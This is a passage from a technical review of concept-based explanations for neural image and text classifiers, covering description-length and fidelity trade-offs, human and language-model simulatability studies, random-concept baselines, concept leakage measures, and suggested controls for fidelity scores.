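Applying the method to ELUDE's 16-class explanation gives a rough comparison between attributes and hidden dimensions. The 29 attributes are yes-or-no values, so they need at most 29 bits per image. The 8 hidden values are continuous, and at 8 bits each they need 64. For the fixed part of the explanation, the attributes need at most 29 × 16 = 464 weights, while the hidden dimensions need 8 × (512 + 16) = 4,224 numbers. Each hidden dimension therefore needs about eight times as many bits per image as an attribute, and about 33 times as many fixed numbers. The 8 bits are an assumption. A proper calculation would lower the precision until the explanation's outputs began to change, much as Ayonrinde and colleagues did for their autoencoders.

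Description length can also reverse a ranking by number of active concepts. Suppose two independent properties, A and B, each occur in 30% of images. One dictionary has a concept for each. Another has three concepts that never occur together: A alone, B alone, and both at once. Ayonrinde and colleagues call the second arrangement *feature splitting*. It always has fewer active concepts on average, here 0.51 instead of 0.60. But a yes-or-no concept that is present with probability p takes, on average,

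H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits to send, so the first dictionary needs 2 × H(0.3) = 1.76 bits per image, and the second needs 2 × H(0.21) + H(0.09) = 1.92. The shorter description keeps A and B separate, as most people would. If A and B nearly always occurred together, the three-concept version would be shorter, and a concept for the pair would make sense.

Ayonrinde and colleagues tried the principle on images of handwritten digits, using autoencoders of different sizes with the same reconstruction error. When many concepts were active, the concepts looked like dots or small fragments. When very few were active, they looked like whole digits copied from the data. The description was shortest between these extremes, where the concepts looked like pen strokes that several digits share. This is encouraging, but the evidence is a visual impression from one simple dataset.

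Short descriptions can be unreadable, as compressed computer files are, so Ayonrinde and colleagues add a second condition, *independent additivity*. A reader must be able to understand each concept separately and combine the meanings by adding them up. A weighted sum of attributes meets this condition. Counting bits also doesn't measure what the reader already knows. An unfamiliar concept takes as few bits to send as "bed", which both sides understand, if the two occur equally often.

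### Including the surrogate in the count

The surrogate corresponds to the decoder in the two-part message, and its size should count toward the total for the same reason. With six yes-or-no attributes and two labels, a weighted sum needs six weights and a constant. A lookup table needs 64 entries, one for every combination of attributes, and each added attribute doubles that number. Both surrogates use the same number of concepts, but with 29 attributes the table would have more than 500 million entries, too many for anyone to read.

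A neural network can hide the same complexity, which is why Kumar and Ahuja allow only a weighted sum. They counted what three surrogates need to get from the concepts to the output of their ResNet-50 classifier:

| Surrogate | Weights learned | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Network that rebuilds the activations, as in the completeness score of Yeh and colleagues | 1 million | 205 million |
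| ICE's own reconstruction, followed by the model's final layer | 0 | 614,000 |
| Weighted sum (SURF) | 0 | 200 |

The first surrogate does about a million times as much arithmetic as the third. An explanation scored with the first surrogate may show the user only a handful of concepts, but the score depends on a calculation that the user never sees and could not perform. The number of operations is an imperfect measure of mental effort, since a person can skip every absent concept, but no shortcut makes up for a millionfold difference.

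In *UFO*, Ramaswamy and colleagues split understandability into three parts: the complexity of the functions, the number of concepts, and whether concept values are yes-or-no, probabilities or unrestricted numbers. In their experiments, they use only linear functions and allow at most 16 concepts, a limit based on a study that measured what people can do with explanations of different lengths.

### How many concepts people can check

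That study, part of *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations*, recruited 125 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Three groups saw photographs of scenes with a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts, depending on the group, and ticked the concepts that were present. As they ticked, the page updated the explanation scores of four scene classes. They then guessed which of the four the model had chosen. A fourth group saw no concepts, only ten example photographs for each class.

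The 32-concept group had 50 people, and each of the others had 25. Most people judged ten photographs, but those with 32 concepts judged five, because the full set was too long and overwhelming.

| Explanation | Median time per photograph | Present concepts recognised | Model's output predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 s | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 s | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 s | 56.8% | 63.6% |
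| Example photographs | 11.6 s | – | 60.0% |

For the concept groups, the last column shows how often the model's class got the highest score when the researchers calculated the scores from participants' ticks, not how often participants guessed the class themselves. The researchers had selected only photographs for which the surrogate matched the model when given the dataset's labels, so anyone who ticked exactly the labelled concepts would have scored 100%. Fidelity fell to about 64% when ordinary viewers supplied the concepts.

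The 4.8-point advantage of concepts over example photographs (64.8% versus 60.0%) is well within the margin of error, which is about 15 points because results varied so much between people. Random guessing among four classes would give 25%, so both kinds of explanation probably helped, but the concepts took longer to use.

Recognition may have fallen for two reasons. People spent less time on each concept as the list grew, about 2.2 seconds with 8 concepts and 1.4 seconds with 32. The longer lists also added concepts that are easier to miss than walls, sky and floors, such as an ashcan, a spotlight and a bucket in the lists of 32. Comparing recognition of the same eight concepts in every group would separate the two effects, but the published results combine all the concepts in each list.

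In the second part of the study, participants chose whether they would prefer an explanation with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts. A chart showed them how many of the model's outputs an explanation of each length matched, with longer explanations matching more. The most popular choice was 16 concepts (33%), followed by 8 (28%) and 32 (21%). Only 6% chose 64, and the remaining 12% chose 4. The paper recommends a limit of 32 based on these choices. Nobody had to use a longer list, so the limit reflects stated preferences more than a measured collapse in performance.

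Several features of the study limit how far it generalises. The participants were crowdworkers who on average had heard of machine learning but did not know it well, and the researchers expect that developers looking for faults might accept longer explanations. Participants chose among only four classes, far fewer than the model's 365. The photographs showed either homes and hotels or commercial buildings and towns, the two groups of scenes where ELUDE's attributes recovered the most outputs. The study also left out photographs on which the surrogate disagreed with the model, so people would do worse in real use.

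The paper contrasts its limit of 32 with earlier methods that use between 112 and 1,197 concepts, but most of those figures count the vocabulary a method selects from. A method can choose from 660 concepts and still show only a few for each decision. The limit applies more directly to the number of concepts a person has to check. The paper's own example of a "bedroom" explanation exceeds the limit with 37 weighted concepts, and ELUDE's 29 attributes are just under it, not counting the hidden dimensions.

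### Replacing the reader with a language model

The researchers spent about $800 to test three list lengths and one alternative. Comparing dozens of explanation methods this way would be very expensive, so *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) used language models as the readers. It measures *simulatability*, which is how well someone who has studied an explanation can predict the model's outputs. The formula is the same as for fidelity, except that the reader, or *simulator*, replaces the surrogate. Simulatability therefore depends on the choice of concepts, the words used to describe them and the reader's ability to apply them.

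The test has three phases:

- In the initial phase, the simulator receives a description of the task and, in some versions, a list of the concepts that matter for each class.
- In the learning phase, it sees 20 texts with the model's outputs, sometimes with the concepts that mattered for each text. Some versions omit this phase.
- In the evaluation phase, it predicts the model's outputs for 20 new texts. It gets no explanations of these texts, because they could give away the answer.

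The models under study classified short biographies by profession, film reviews by sentiment and tweets by emotion. The model had misclassified half of the 40 texts, so a simulator that simply did the task well would match it only about half the time. Poché and colleagues compared five ways of finding concepts with two baselines, one that used individual neurons as concepts and one with no explanation. They ran over 20,000 experiments for about $7, with GPT-4o-mini as the simulator.

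Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), the technique behind ICE, ranked first. Sparse autoencoders and independent component analysis came next, then individual neurons, then no explanation. Principal component analysis and singular value decomposition ranked last, slightly worse than no explanation. The differences are small. NMF beat no explanation by an average of 7.6 percentage points and individual neurons by only 1.0.

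Explanations helped only when the researchers hid the class names, for instance by replacing "surgeon" with "Class_0". With the real names, GPT-4o-mini did about equally well with or without explanations, apparently because it classified the texts itself and ignored the concepts. With hidden names and no examples, explanations raised the score by 15.0 points. Much of that gain probably came from learning what the classes were, since a simulator told that "surgery" and "scalpel" count towards Class_0 can guess that the class is surgeons. The gain was 5.8 points when the simulator also saw 20 texts with the model's outputs, which also help identify the classes. Explanations of individual texts added nothing further.

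Poché and colleagues also computed rank correlations between simulatability and different ways of counting concepts. The correlation was near zero for the total number of concepts (−0.08), moderately negative for the number active in a typical text (−0.38), and most negative for the share of all concepts active at once (−0.62). This supports counting concepts per decision. But the prompts left out every concept with less than 5% of the importance, so a simulator never had to read all 500 concepts in the largest sets, and the total had little chance to affect simulatability.

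The main objection is that the simulators are not people. Poché and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models and human participants tended to reach similar conclusions, but they acknowledge that there is no proof people would rank the methods the same way. Two other language models, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro, also ranked NMF first. That is weak evidence about human readers, because language models learn from similar text and may share the same habits. People and language models are likely to differ most on long explanations. A language model can read hundreds of concept names in seconds, while the participants who had to check 32 concepts took 46 seconds per photograph and missed more than two fifths of the concepts in it.

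## How fidelity changes as concepts are added

An explanation with more concepts can usually match more of a model's outputs, but it takes more work to read. The *trade-off curve* gives the highest fidelity that an explanation with at most K concepts can reach, for each K, so it shows how much fidelity each extra concept can add.

### Why the curve cannot fall

Fix the model F, the N inputs, the vocabulary of concepts and the form of the surrogate, for example a weighted sum plus a constant. Let S_K be the set of all surrogates of that form with non-zero weights on at most K concepts. The curve is

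T(K) = max over E in S_K of (1/N) Σ 1[E(xᵢ) = F(xᵢ)]

An explanation that uses no concepts can only give the same answer for every input, so T(0) is the lowest fidelity. When K is the size of the vocabulary, T(K) is the highest fidelity an explanation of that form can reach with that vocabulary.

The proof that T never falls takes two steps. A surrogate that uses at most K concepts also uses at most K + 1, so every member of S_K is also in S_{K+1}. The best surrogate in S_K is therefore still available when the limit rises, and the new maximum is at least as high:

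T(K + 1) ≥ T(K)

In practical terms, anyone can add a concept, give it a weight of zero and keep every output the same.

The best set of two concepts need not contain the best single concept. Suppose a model outputs "kitchen" exactly when a photograph contains both a sink and a stove. Predicting "kitchen" whenever there are tiles might match 90% of the model's outputs, while using only the sink or only the stove might match 80%. The best single concept is then "tiles", but the best pair is "sink" and "stove", which matches 100%. A search that starts with "tiles" and adds one concept at a time never finds that pair.

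### Why measured curves fall anyway

The proof applies only to the data used for fitting. On new images, an explanation that uses more concepts can have lower fidelity, because some of its weights reflect chance patterns in the fitting images. Ramaswamy and colleagues measure ELUDE's fidelity on held-out images, so it is not guaranteed to rise as concepts are added.

Many methods also discover a new set of concepts for each K. If a method splits activations into five parts and then starts again with six, the six parts may include none of the original five. S_K is then not contained in S_{K+1}, so the proof fails even on the fitting data.

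Training on a different loss has a similar effect. Suppose an explanation rebuilds a network's activations from three perpendicular directions, and a photograph has the values 2, 3 and 2 along them. The first and third values count towards "kitchen" and the second towards "bathroom", so the model favours "kitchen" by 2 − 3 + 2 = 1.

| Directions used | Distance from the true activations | Lead for "kitchen" | Label |
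|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3.6 | 2 | kitchen |
| First and second | 2.0 | −1 | bathroom |
| All three | 0 | 1 | kitchen |

Each added direction brings the activations closer to their true values, but the second one changes the label from right to wrong. If many photographs are like this one, fidelity falls when the second direction is added, even though the reconstruction error steadily decreases.

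Finding the true maximum is also hard, because there are about 2.4 billion ways to choose six attributes from ELUDE's 112, and each needs its own fit. Researchers instead penalize the weights, which usually finds a good set but not always the best one. On the fitting data, a measured curve is therefore a lower limit on T.

### A curve that stays flat until the last concept

Yeh and colleagues give an example in which it would be a mistake to stop adding concepts after several bring no improvement. The input consists of m independent bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the model outputs their exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when an odd number of the bits are 1. Each bit is one concept.

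If m = 3 and the first two bits are 1 and 0, the output is 1 when the third bit is 0 and 0 when it is 1. Both cases are equally likely, so the two known bits give no information about the output. For any m, if one bit is unknown, the best possible guess is right half the time. A completeness score subtracts the accuracy of guessing, so it is 0 for any m − 1 concepts and 1 for all m concepts.

Fidelity also depends on the type of surrogate. Suppose a model outputs 1 only when an odd number of its three input bits are 1. The best weighted sum outputs 1 when at most one bit is 1, which is right for six of the eight combinations and wrong for 000 and 111. An explanation like ELUDE's, which uses a weighted sum, could therefore reach at most 75% fidelity.

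| Bits used | Best fidelity of any surrogate | Best fidelity of a weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 100% | 75% |

The XOR example also shows why the gain from adding a concept is a poor measure of its importance. The last bit added produces the whole gain, whichever bit it is. ConceptSHAP, Yeh and colleagues' importance score, instead averages each concept's gain over all the orders in which the concepts could be added. Each bit comes last in 1/m of the orders, so each gets an importance of 1/m.

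Real classifiers are unlikely to behave like a pure XOR, and flat stretches often come from duplicate concepts instead. When Yeh and colleagues asked their method for 70 concepts to explain a classifier of 50 kinds of animals, some of the directions it found were nearly identical, and removing the duplicates left 53. A duplicate adds to K but contributes almost no new information. Because an XOR and duplicate concepts can produce the same flat curve, people have to inspect the concepts or test them in combination to tell which is the cause.

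### Choosing a point on the curve

Most papers publish one explanation instead of the whole curve, and they choose it in one of three ways.

- *The bend.* ELUDE's attribute-only explanations use the sparsity penalty at which the curve's slope changes sharply. The best penalty varied between models: it was 40 times weaker for the two bird classifiers than for the 16-class scene model.
- *A fixed budget.* According to Kumar and Ahuja, earlier work set the number of concepts arbitrarily, at 10 for ICE and 25 for CRAFT. *UFO* uses 16 or 32, based on the human study in *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations*.
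- *A fidelity target.* The researcher takes the shortest explanation that reaches a set level. ELUDE's r_all, the smallest rank at which the features alone can mimic the model, is a choice of this kind.

These rules can lead to very different explanations. Consider an invented curve:

| Concepts | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 82% | 83% |

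An explanation limited to eight concepts reaches 70% fidelity, and reaching 82% requires 32 concepts. The location of the bend in the curve depends on the scale of the horizontal axis. On a linear axis, the slope drops most at two concepts, from 10 percentage points per concept to 5. On a logarithmic axis, the line is straight up to 16 concepts and then flattens abruptly. Four researchers using these different criteria could therefore publish explanations with 2, 8, 16 and 32 concepts from the same data, and report fidelities from 50% to 82%.

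A concept budget makes sense when the reader's time is the main constraint, and a fidelity target makes sense when someone will rely on the explanation to predict the model's outputs. Stopping at the bend in the curve is the hardest to justify, because the bend depends on the axis and shows only that further concepts bring smaller gains, not that the explanation is good enough. ELUDE's 16-class explanation, for example, reached only 46.2% fidelity at the chosen bend. ELUDE's appendix includes the full curves, so readers can apply a different rule. The horizontal axis of these curves counts non-zero weights instead of attributes, so an attribute used for five classes counts five times.

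Some studies plot a measure other than fidelity against the number of concepts. *CoLa-DCE* (Motzkus, Hellert and Schmid, 2024) tests whether changing a few concepts in a photograph can change the label a classifier gives it. Each concept is one channel of the network. When 20 concepts could guide the changes, 82.1% of the altered images got the intended label from a VGG16 network, compared with 95.6% when all channels could. In a test on another layer, ten concepts were enough for more than 75%. The method lifts the limit on concepts for the last 50 steps of image generation, which slightly inflates the success rates for small numbers of concepts.

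### Seven methods with more and more concepts

Kumar and Ahuja (2026) measured how seven concept-discovery methods improve as they find more concepts. They used the ResNet-50 from their main benchmark, which classifies 101 kinds of object, and fitted each method repeatedly with increasing numbers of concepts. They evaluated the results with SURF, their measure of errors in the scores and probabilities of all classes.

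| Methods | Result as concepts were added |
|---|---|
| MCD, HU-MCD | Errors fell steadily, then levelled off |
| Sparse autoencoder | Errors fell at first, then oscillated |
| CDISCO, CRAFT, C-SHAP, ICE | Little improvement, or worse on at least one of the two errors |

The experiment meets almost none of the proof's conditions, so these results do not contradict it. The images were new, most methods were trained to rebuild activations, and each number of concepts required a new fit. SURF also takes each concept's importance directly from the method and fits no weights. If a method assigns a new concept a badly scaled importance, SURF cannot set it to zero, so the concept makes the total worse.

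MCD and HU-MCD improve steadily as concepts are added because their surrogate leaves out only the part of the activations outside the subspaces they use as concepts. This part is the only source of error, since Kumar and Ahuja took the importances for both methods from the model's final layer. It shrinks as the subspaces cover more of the feature space, and the error would be zero if they covered all of it. The other five methods have no such guarantee.

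Kumar and Ahuja suggest choosing the number of concepts at which the errors level off. This works for MCD and HU-MCD, but the other five methods have no clear plateau. The share of matching labels would also be a poor guide here. With five concepts per class, four of the seven methods already matched at least 98.9% of the model's labels, so their fidelity could barely improve even though their scores were still far from the model's.

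*Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (Grobrugge, 2025) introduces HU-MCD, which was designed to make MCD's concepts easier to understand by finding them in image segments that usually correspond to whole objects or parts. HU-MCD had lower errors than MCD when both found few concepts but higher errors when both found many, so which method looks better depends on the number of concepts at which they are compared.

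### UFO: trading readable concept values for closer matches

An explanation can also become harder to read without getting longer. In *UFO*, Ramaswamy and colleagues fix the number of concepts and vary two other properties, with three levels each. The levels of output matching are:

- *Most faithful:* the explanation must reproduce all the model's scores on every possible image.
- *Somewhat faithful:* it must reproduce all the scores on the probe images.
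- *Least faithful:* it must reproduce only the predicted label on the probe images.

The levels of concept encoding are:

- *Most understandable:* each concept is a yes-or-no label from human annotators.
- *Somewhat understandable:* each concept is a probability between 0 and 1, which the explanation estimates from the model's features.
- *Least understandable:* each concept is an unrestricted number, also calculated from the features.

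Nobody can fit an explanation to every possible image, so the experiments cover the other six combinations. Ramaswamy and colleagues explained scene classifiers with 2 and 16 classes, using 16 concepts for the smaller model and 32 for the larger one. They report the average distance between the explanation's outputs and the model's, so lower is better:

| Concept values | 2 classes, fitted to all scores | 2 classes, fitted to the label | 16 classes, fitted to all scores | 16 classes, fitted to the label |
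|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 4.20 | 7.13 | 2.95 | 12.59 |
| Probabilities | 6.79 | 5.00 | 2.54 | 7.81 |
| Unrestricted numbers | 0.93 | 15.08 | 1.26 | 9.81 |

The paper concludes that explanations match the model less closely as they become more understandable. If so, fidelity should fall from top to bottom in every column, but it does so in only one of the four. When only the label has to match, unrestricted numbers are worse than probabilities with both two and 16 classes. With two classes, they are the worst choice and have three times the error of probabilities. When all scores have to match, probabilities are worse than yes-or-no values with two classes.

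The label columns probably look odd because Ramaswamy and colleagues trained those explanations with cross-entropy but scored them by their distance from the model's scores. Cross-entropy rewards high confidence in the model's label, however confident the model was. Suppose the model's scores for two classes are 3 and 0. An explanation that copies them exactly has a loss of 0.049. One with scores of 10 and 0 has a loss of 0.00005, but its distance from the model is 7. Unrestricted concept values make it easier to separate the classes and push the scores apart, so the error of 15.08 could come from an explanation that matches the labels very well. The table contains only distances, so it doesn't show whether fidelity follows the claimed trade-off.

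This cannot explain the 6.79 in the first column, where training and scoring used the same distance. One possible cause is that the researchers removed correlated concepts separately for each encoding, so each encoding had a different vocabulary. They also chose one setting by how many labels the explanation matched, not by distance.

Some results support the trade-off. Unrestricted numbers have by far the lowest error whenever the explanation has to match all the scores. They also have lower errors than yes-or-no labels on a third task, explaining the 20 most common labels of the 365-class model. The errors are 2.20 against 4.12 when fitted to the scores, and 23.80 against 60.43 when fitted to the label.

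But explanations that use unrestricted numbers have an unfair advantage. Each number is a weighted sum of the network's features, and the explanation's output is a weighted sum of those numbers. With at least as many concepts as classes, some choice of weights copies the model's final layer exactly. Only a penalty for disagreeing with the human annotations discourages this. The researchers chose the penalty's strength, between 0.005 and 1, by how well the explanation matched the model, which tends to favour a weak penalty. The low errors may therefore come partly from concepts that no longer mean what their names suggest.

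### Is the trade-off inherent?

Kumar and Ahuja write that "simplifications made for interpretability inevitably reduce faithfulness". The alternative view is that short explanations are inaccurate mainly because they use the wrong concepts, and that better concepts would make them accurate without making them longer.

A counting argument gives the strongest support for an inherent trade-off. A model with two labels can label N inputs in 2^N ways, but there are at most 2^b different explanations of b bits. An explanation with 90% fidelity may be wrong on a tenth of the inputs, so each one covers at most about 2^(0.47N) of the possible labellings, where 0.47 is the entropy H(0.1). To cover every labelling, the explanations need

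b ≥ (1 − 0.47) N = 0.53 N

For some models, an explanation must be at least 530 bits long to reach 90% fidelity on 1,000 images, whatever concepts it uses. Better concepts can make some models easier to explain, but only by making others harder.

This argument's weakness is that it concerns all possible models, most of which label images at random. Trained networks have far more regular outputs. Just six attributes explained 95.7% of the indoor–outdoor classifier's outputs.

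A flat fidelity curve may be due to the concept vocabulary. In the XOR example, fidelity stays flat until the last bit is added, but adding the single concept "an odd number of bits are 1" to the vocabulary gives 100% fidelity at K = 1. Similarly, one direction per class, copied from a real network's final layer, is enough for a perfect result on SURF.

Neither example removes the difficulty completely. To decide whether the number of 1s is odd, a reader still has to check every bit, so the work has moved from the explanation into the definition of the concept. The copied directions have no meaning apart from the labels they produce. If any concept is allowed, "whatever the model calls a kitchen" explains every kitchen perfectly but gives the reader no information. The claim about vocabulary is only interesting if people can understand the concepts without already knowing the model's output.

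ELUDE provides some evidence about concepts of that kind. With 16 classes, the attributes fell about 32 points short of the refitted final layer, and four hidden dimensions closed about three quarters of that gap. Most of the gap therefore came from a few missing quantities rather than thousands of small details, which favours the vocabulary explanation.

However, the hidden dimensions are continuous and were fitted to the model's outputs, so four new yes-or-no attributes would probably recover less. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest turning these dimensions into named attributes. To test this directly, researchers could have people label the probe images for themes such as "castle-like building", then refit the explanation with those labels in place of the hidden dimensions. If fidelity stayed above 70%, the original vocabulary was the main problem. If it fell back towards 46%, the hidden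 dimensions carried information that the names do not capture.

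## Why meaningless concepts can score well

An explanation can have high fidelity even if its concepts don't match their names. If the concept values are continuous and the weights are free to fit the model's outputs, enough random concepts will reproduce a linear output layer exactly.

### Any full set of directions will do

Suppose a model has two features, z₁ and z₂, and labels a photograph "kitchen" when 2z₁ − z₂ is above zero and "street" otherwise. Take two other directions and give them arbitrary names:

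jazz = z₁ + z₂

Tuesday = z₁ − z₂

To rebuild the model's score, the weights p on jazz and q on Tuesday must satisfy p + q = 2 and p − q = −1, so p = 0.5 and q = 1.5.

| Features | Model's score | Jazz | Tuesday | 0.5 × jazz + 1.5 × Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| 1, 3 | −1 | 4 | −2 | −1 |

The two scores agree on every possible photograph, and any two directions would work as long as one is not a multiple of the other. Jazz alone would not be enough, because both photographs have a jazz value of 4. A surrogate using only jazz therefore gives them the same label, while the model gives them different ones.

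The same argument works for d features. Let W be the table whose rows are d independent directions, so that the concept values are Wz, and let w be the model's weights for one class. The weights w̃ = (Wᵀ)⁻¹w then give

w̃ᵀWz = wᵀW⁻¹Wz = wᵀz

for every z. A ResNet-18 has 512 features, so 512 directions are enough for all its classes. Directions drawn at random from a normal distribution are independent with probability 1.

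The argument applies only when a method computes concept values from the features and fits weights to the outputs. It does not apply to ELUDE's attributes, because people supply their values, or to SURF's surrogate, because it fits no weights. The argument does cover methods that compute concepts from the features as unrestricted numbers and then fit a final layer.

### Random concepts in smaller numbers

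Most explanations use fewer concepts than the network has features. Srivastava and colleagues proved a result for this case. They draw k directions at random, leave them untrained, and fit the best possible weights. The average squared error in one class's score is then

E(k) ≤ λ (1 − k/d) ‖w‖² if k < d, and E(k) = 0 if k ≥ d

where λ is the largest variance of the features along any direction. The surrogate can reproduce the part of w that lies in the space spanned by the k directions, and it loses the rest. A random k-dimensional space contains, on average, a share k/d of the squared length of w. With 512 features, 128 random concepts therefore lower the bound by a quarter, and 256 lower it by half.

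The bound can underestimate how well random concepts do, because it assumes the features vary equally in every direction. If they varied along only 50 of the 512 dimensions, 50 random concepts would reproduce every score exactly. The bound also applies to scores rather than labels, and labels can match even when the scores are far off.

Srivastava and colleagues then tested random concepts by putting an untrained concept layer on several networks and fitting a sparse final layer. They limited the number of effective concepts (NEC), the average number of concepts per class, to between 5 and 30. They report accuracy against the true labels, not fidelity. CLIP is a network trained to match images with captions, and CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs in ten classes.

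| Dataset and network | Random concepts available | Random, NEC of 5 | Random, average for NEC of 5 to 30 | VLG-CBM, NEC of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CLIP | 1,024 | 67.6% | 77.5% | 88.6% |
| ImageNet, CLIP | 4,096 | 18.0% | 39.6% | 59.7% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 4,096 | 41.5% | 62.0% | 73.2% |
| Birds, CLIP | 512 | 25.4% | 40.1% | 60.4% |
| Birds, ResNet-18 | 512 | 68.9% | 73.4% | 75.8% |

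Srivastava and colleagues conclude that a small NEC keeps random concepts from scoring well. That holds for the first four rows but not for the last, where random concepts came within 7 points of VLG-CBM and beat LF-CBM, a method with named concepts, by 15. The ResNet-18 in that row had already learned to identify these birds, so its features probably separated the species well, and the fit could use a different five of the 512 random directions for each species. Random concepts therefore still need to be tested at the same NEC, even when it is low.

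### Randomising an explanation step by step

Kumar and Ahuja used random concepts to test the evaluation methods themselves. They started with a perfect explanation of their ResNet-50 classifier of 101 kinds of object, which had one concept per class, with its direction and importance copied from the final layer. They then replaced the importances with random numbers between 0 and 1, and finally replaced the directions as well. A sound evaluation should give lower scores at each step. The table shows the share of labels matched, averaged over ten runs:

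| Surrogate | Perfect explanation | Random importances | Random importances and directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned network | 9.0% | 9.0% | 97.6% |
| ICE's reconstruction | 100% | 100% | 3.3% |
| SURF's weighted sum | 100% | 97.5% | 1.3% |

The learned network has the same design as the one in Yeh and colleagues' completeness score. Kumar and Ahuja trained it to reproduce the model's class probabilities. With random concepts it matched 97.6% of the labels, so 101 random directions kept enough information to tell the classes apart, and the network learned to decode it. A network this flexible can score well whether or not the concepts mean anything. The network reproduced little beyond the top class, since its ranking of the 101 classes was almost unrelated to the model's (rank correlation 0.02).

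The 9.0% for the perfect explanation is probably a training failure. Multiplying each perfect concept value by its importance gives the model's score, apart from a constant, so the network had all the information it needed. When trained to match scores instead of probabilities, it matched only about 6% of labels in all three settings. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that this kind of evaluation favours random concepts over correct ones, but the 97.6% still shows that the evaluation can't rule out random ones.

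SURF's 97.5% label match with random importances shows a weakness of label matching. A surrogate that shrinks the class scores can still pick the right label while getting the probabilities badly wrong. In the experiment, the average probability error was 0.862 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The 97.5% is a correct measurement of fidelity. The directions were right, and they were enough to determine the label. But the importances are meant to show how much each concept counted, and comparing labels barely tested them. ICE's reconstruction does not use them, so its score stayed at 100%. The test had only one concept per class, so a random importance could only rescale a whole class score. With several concepts per class, random importances would also change the concepts' relative weights, which might change more labels.

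### Leakage: what a "red wing" score can carry

Even an accurate concept can bring in information that its name does not cover. Suppose a model scores "red wing" as follows for four equally common species:

| Species | Wing | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | red | 0.9 |
| B | red | 0.7 |
| C | not red | 0.3 |
| D | not red | 0.1 |

If scores above 0.5 count as "red", the concept is correct in every photograph. But the score also identifies the species. If the model always names the right species, a surrogate with one weight and one constant per species could match it perfectly using this concept alone. If the concept had only yes-or-no values, the surrogate could match at most 50% of the model's outputs.

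Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure this excess for each concept i:

leakageᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y))

Here ĉᵢ is the model's value for the concept, cᵢ is the true value, and y is the class label. H(y) is the uncertainty about the label in bits, and the mutual information I is the number of bits by which knowing the concept reduces it. Four equally common species give H(y) = 2. Knowing whether the wing is red removes 1 bit, and knowing the model's value for that concept removes 2, so leakage is (2 − 1) / 2 = 0.5. Leakage for a whole model is the average over its concepts. If the aim is to check a fidelity figure, y should be the model's output instead of the true label.

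Leakage is hard to see in ordinary accuracy figures. On images of simple 3D shapes, Parisini and colleagues compared two concept bottleneck models that differed only in how strongly training had penalised concept errors. Both predicted concepts and labels with 100% accuracy. When the researchers replaced the predicted concept values with the true ones, one model did as well as a final stage trained on the true values, while the other fell 67.4 percentage points short. On three synthetic datasets, the correlation between the leakage score and this shortfall ranged from 0.75 to 0.84.

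In 2026, Alshami and colleagues applied the same formula to six bottleneck models on three sets of photographs. The three models that passed yes-or-no values to the final stage had almost no leakage, and the three with continuous representations consistently had more. The effect on accuracy was largest on PartImageNet, which has only 40 part labels for 158 classes:

| Input to the final stage | Accuracy on PartImageNet |
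|---|---|
| Continuous concept representations | 71–75% |
| Predicted yes-or-no values | 9–10% |
| True yes-or-no values | about 12% |

All six models predicted the parts with 98–99% accuracy. About 60 points of the continuous models' accuracy therefore came from something other than which parts were present, and a reader shown only a list of parts would not learn what it was.

Leakage also depends on the dataset. In *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), Debole, Passerini and colleagues order the concepts from least to most correlated with the label. They then measure how much better a linear classifier predicts the label from the model's values for the first few concepts than from the true values. The average gain, rescaled to a maximum of 1, is their leakage score. VLG-CBM scored 0.92 when predicting gender from photographs of celebrities,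 but only 0.02 on birds. A standard bottleneck model scored 0.41 and 0.10. Poor concepts can also score low, because concepts with little information of any kind have little to leak. LaBo scored 0.01 on the birds but was by far the worst at identifying them.

Both measures have blind spots. The formula of Parisini and colleagues examines one concept at a time, so it can miss information that several concepts carry only in combination. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, instead ask how much all the model's concept values add once the true values are known:

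I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

In the four-species example, this is 1 bit. In practice, estimating the two terms requires training two classifiers. In simulations, the estimates mostly fell as Makonnen and colleagues reduced the leakage, but a few were negative, which is impossible for the true quantity.

*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) argues that leakage of extra information about the task can improve accuracy when the list of concepts is incomplete, but that leakage between concepts is always undesirable. The first point makes sense for a bottleneck model, which is built to predict well. In a post-hoc explanation, leakage raises fidelity without helping the reader understand the model any better.

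### Four controls for a fidelity score

A report of fidelity should include four comparisons, each with the same kind of surrogate and the same held-out inputs as the original score.

| Control | Reassuring result | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| The same number of random concepts | Fidelity is much lower | Any concepts would have done as well |
| Concept labels shuffled across inputs | Fidelity falls to the floor, or to the level of random directions | The score does not depend on what the labels describe |
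| Yes-or-no values instead of continuous ones | Fidelity stays close to the original | The score depends on leakage through numerical values |
| A small fixed number of concepts | Fidelity stays high | The score depends on having enough directions to span the feature space |

The random concepts should resemble the real ones. When the real concepts are computed from the features, the random ones can be random directions in the feature space. When the real concepts are human yes-or-no labels, coin flips with the right frequencies are too easy to beat, because they have no connection to the images. A harder baseline is to threshold random directions in the feature space so that each random concept is present as often as a real one.

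Fidelity with random concepts can also replace the fidelity of a constant answer as the floor when rescaling a score. If an explanation matches 80% of outputs and a constant answer matches 20%, the explanation achieves (80 − 20) / (100 − 20) = 75% of the possible improvement over the constant answer. If random concepts match 70%, it achieves only (80 − 70) / (100 − 70) = 33% of the possible improvement over random concepts.

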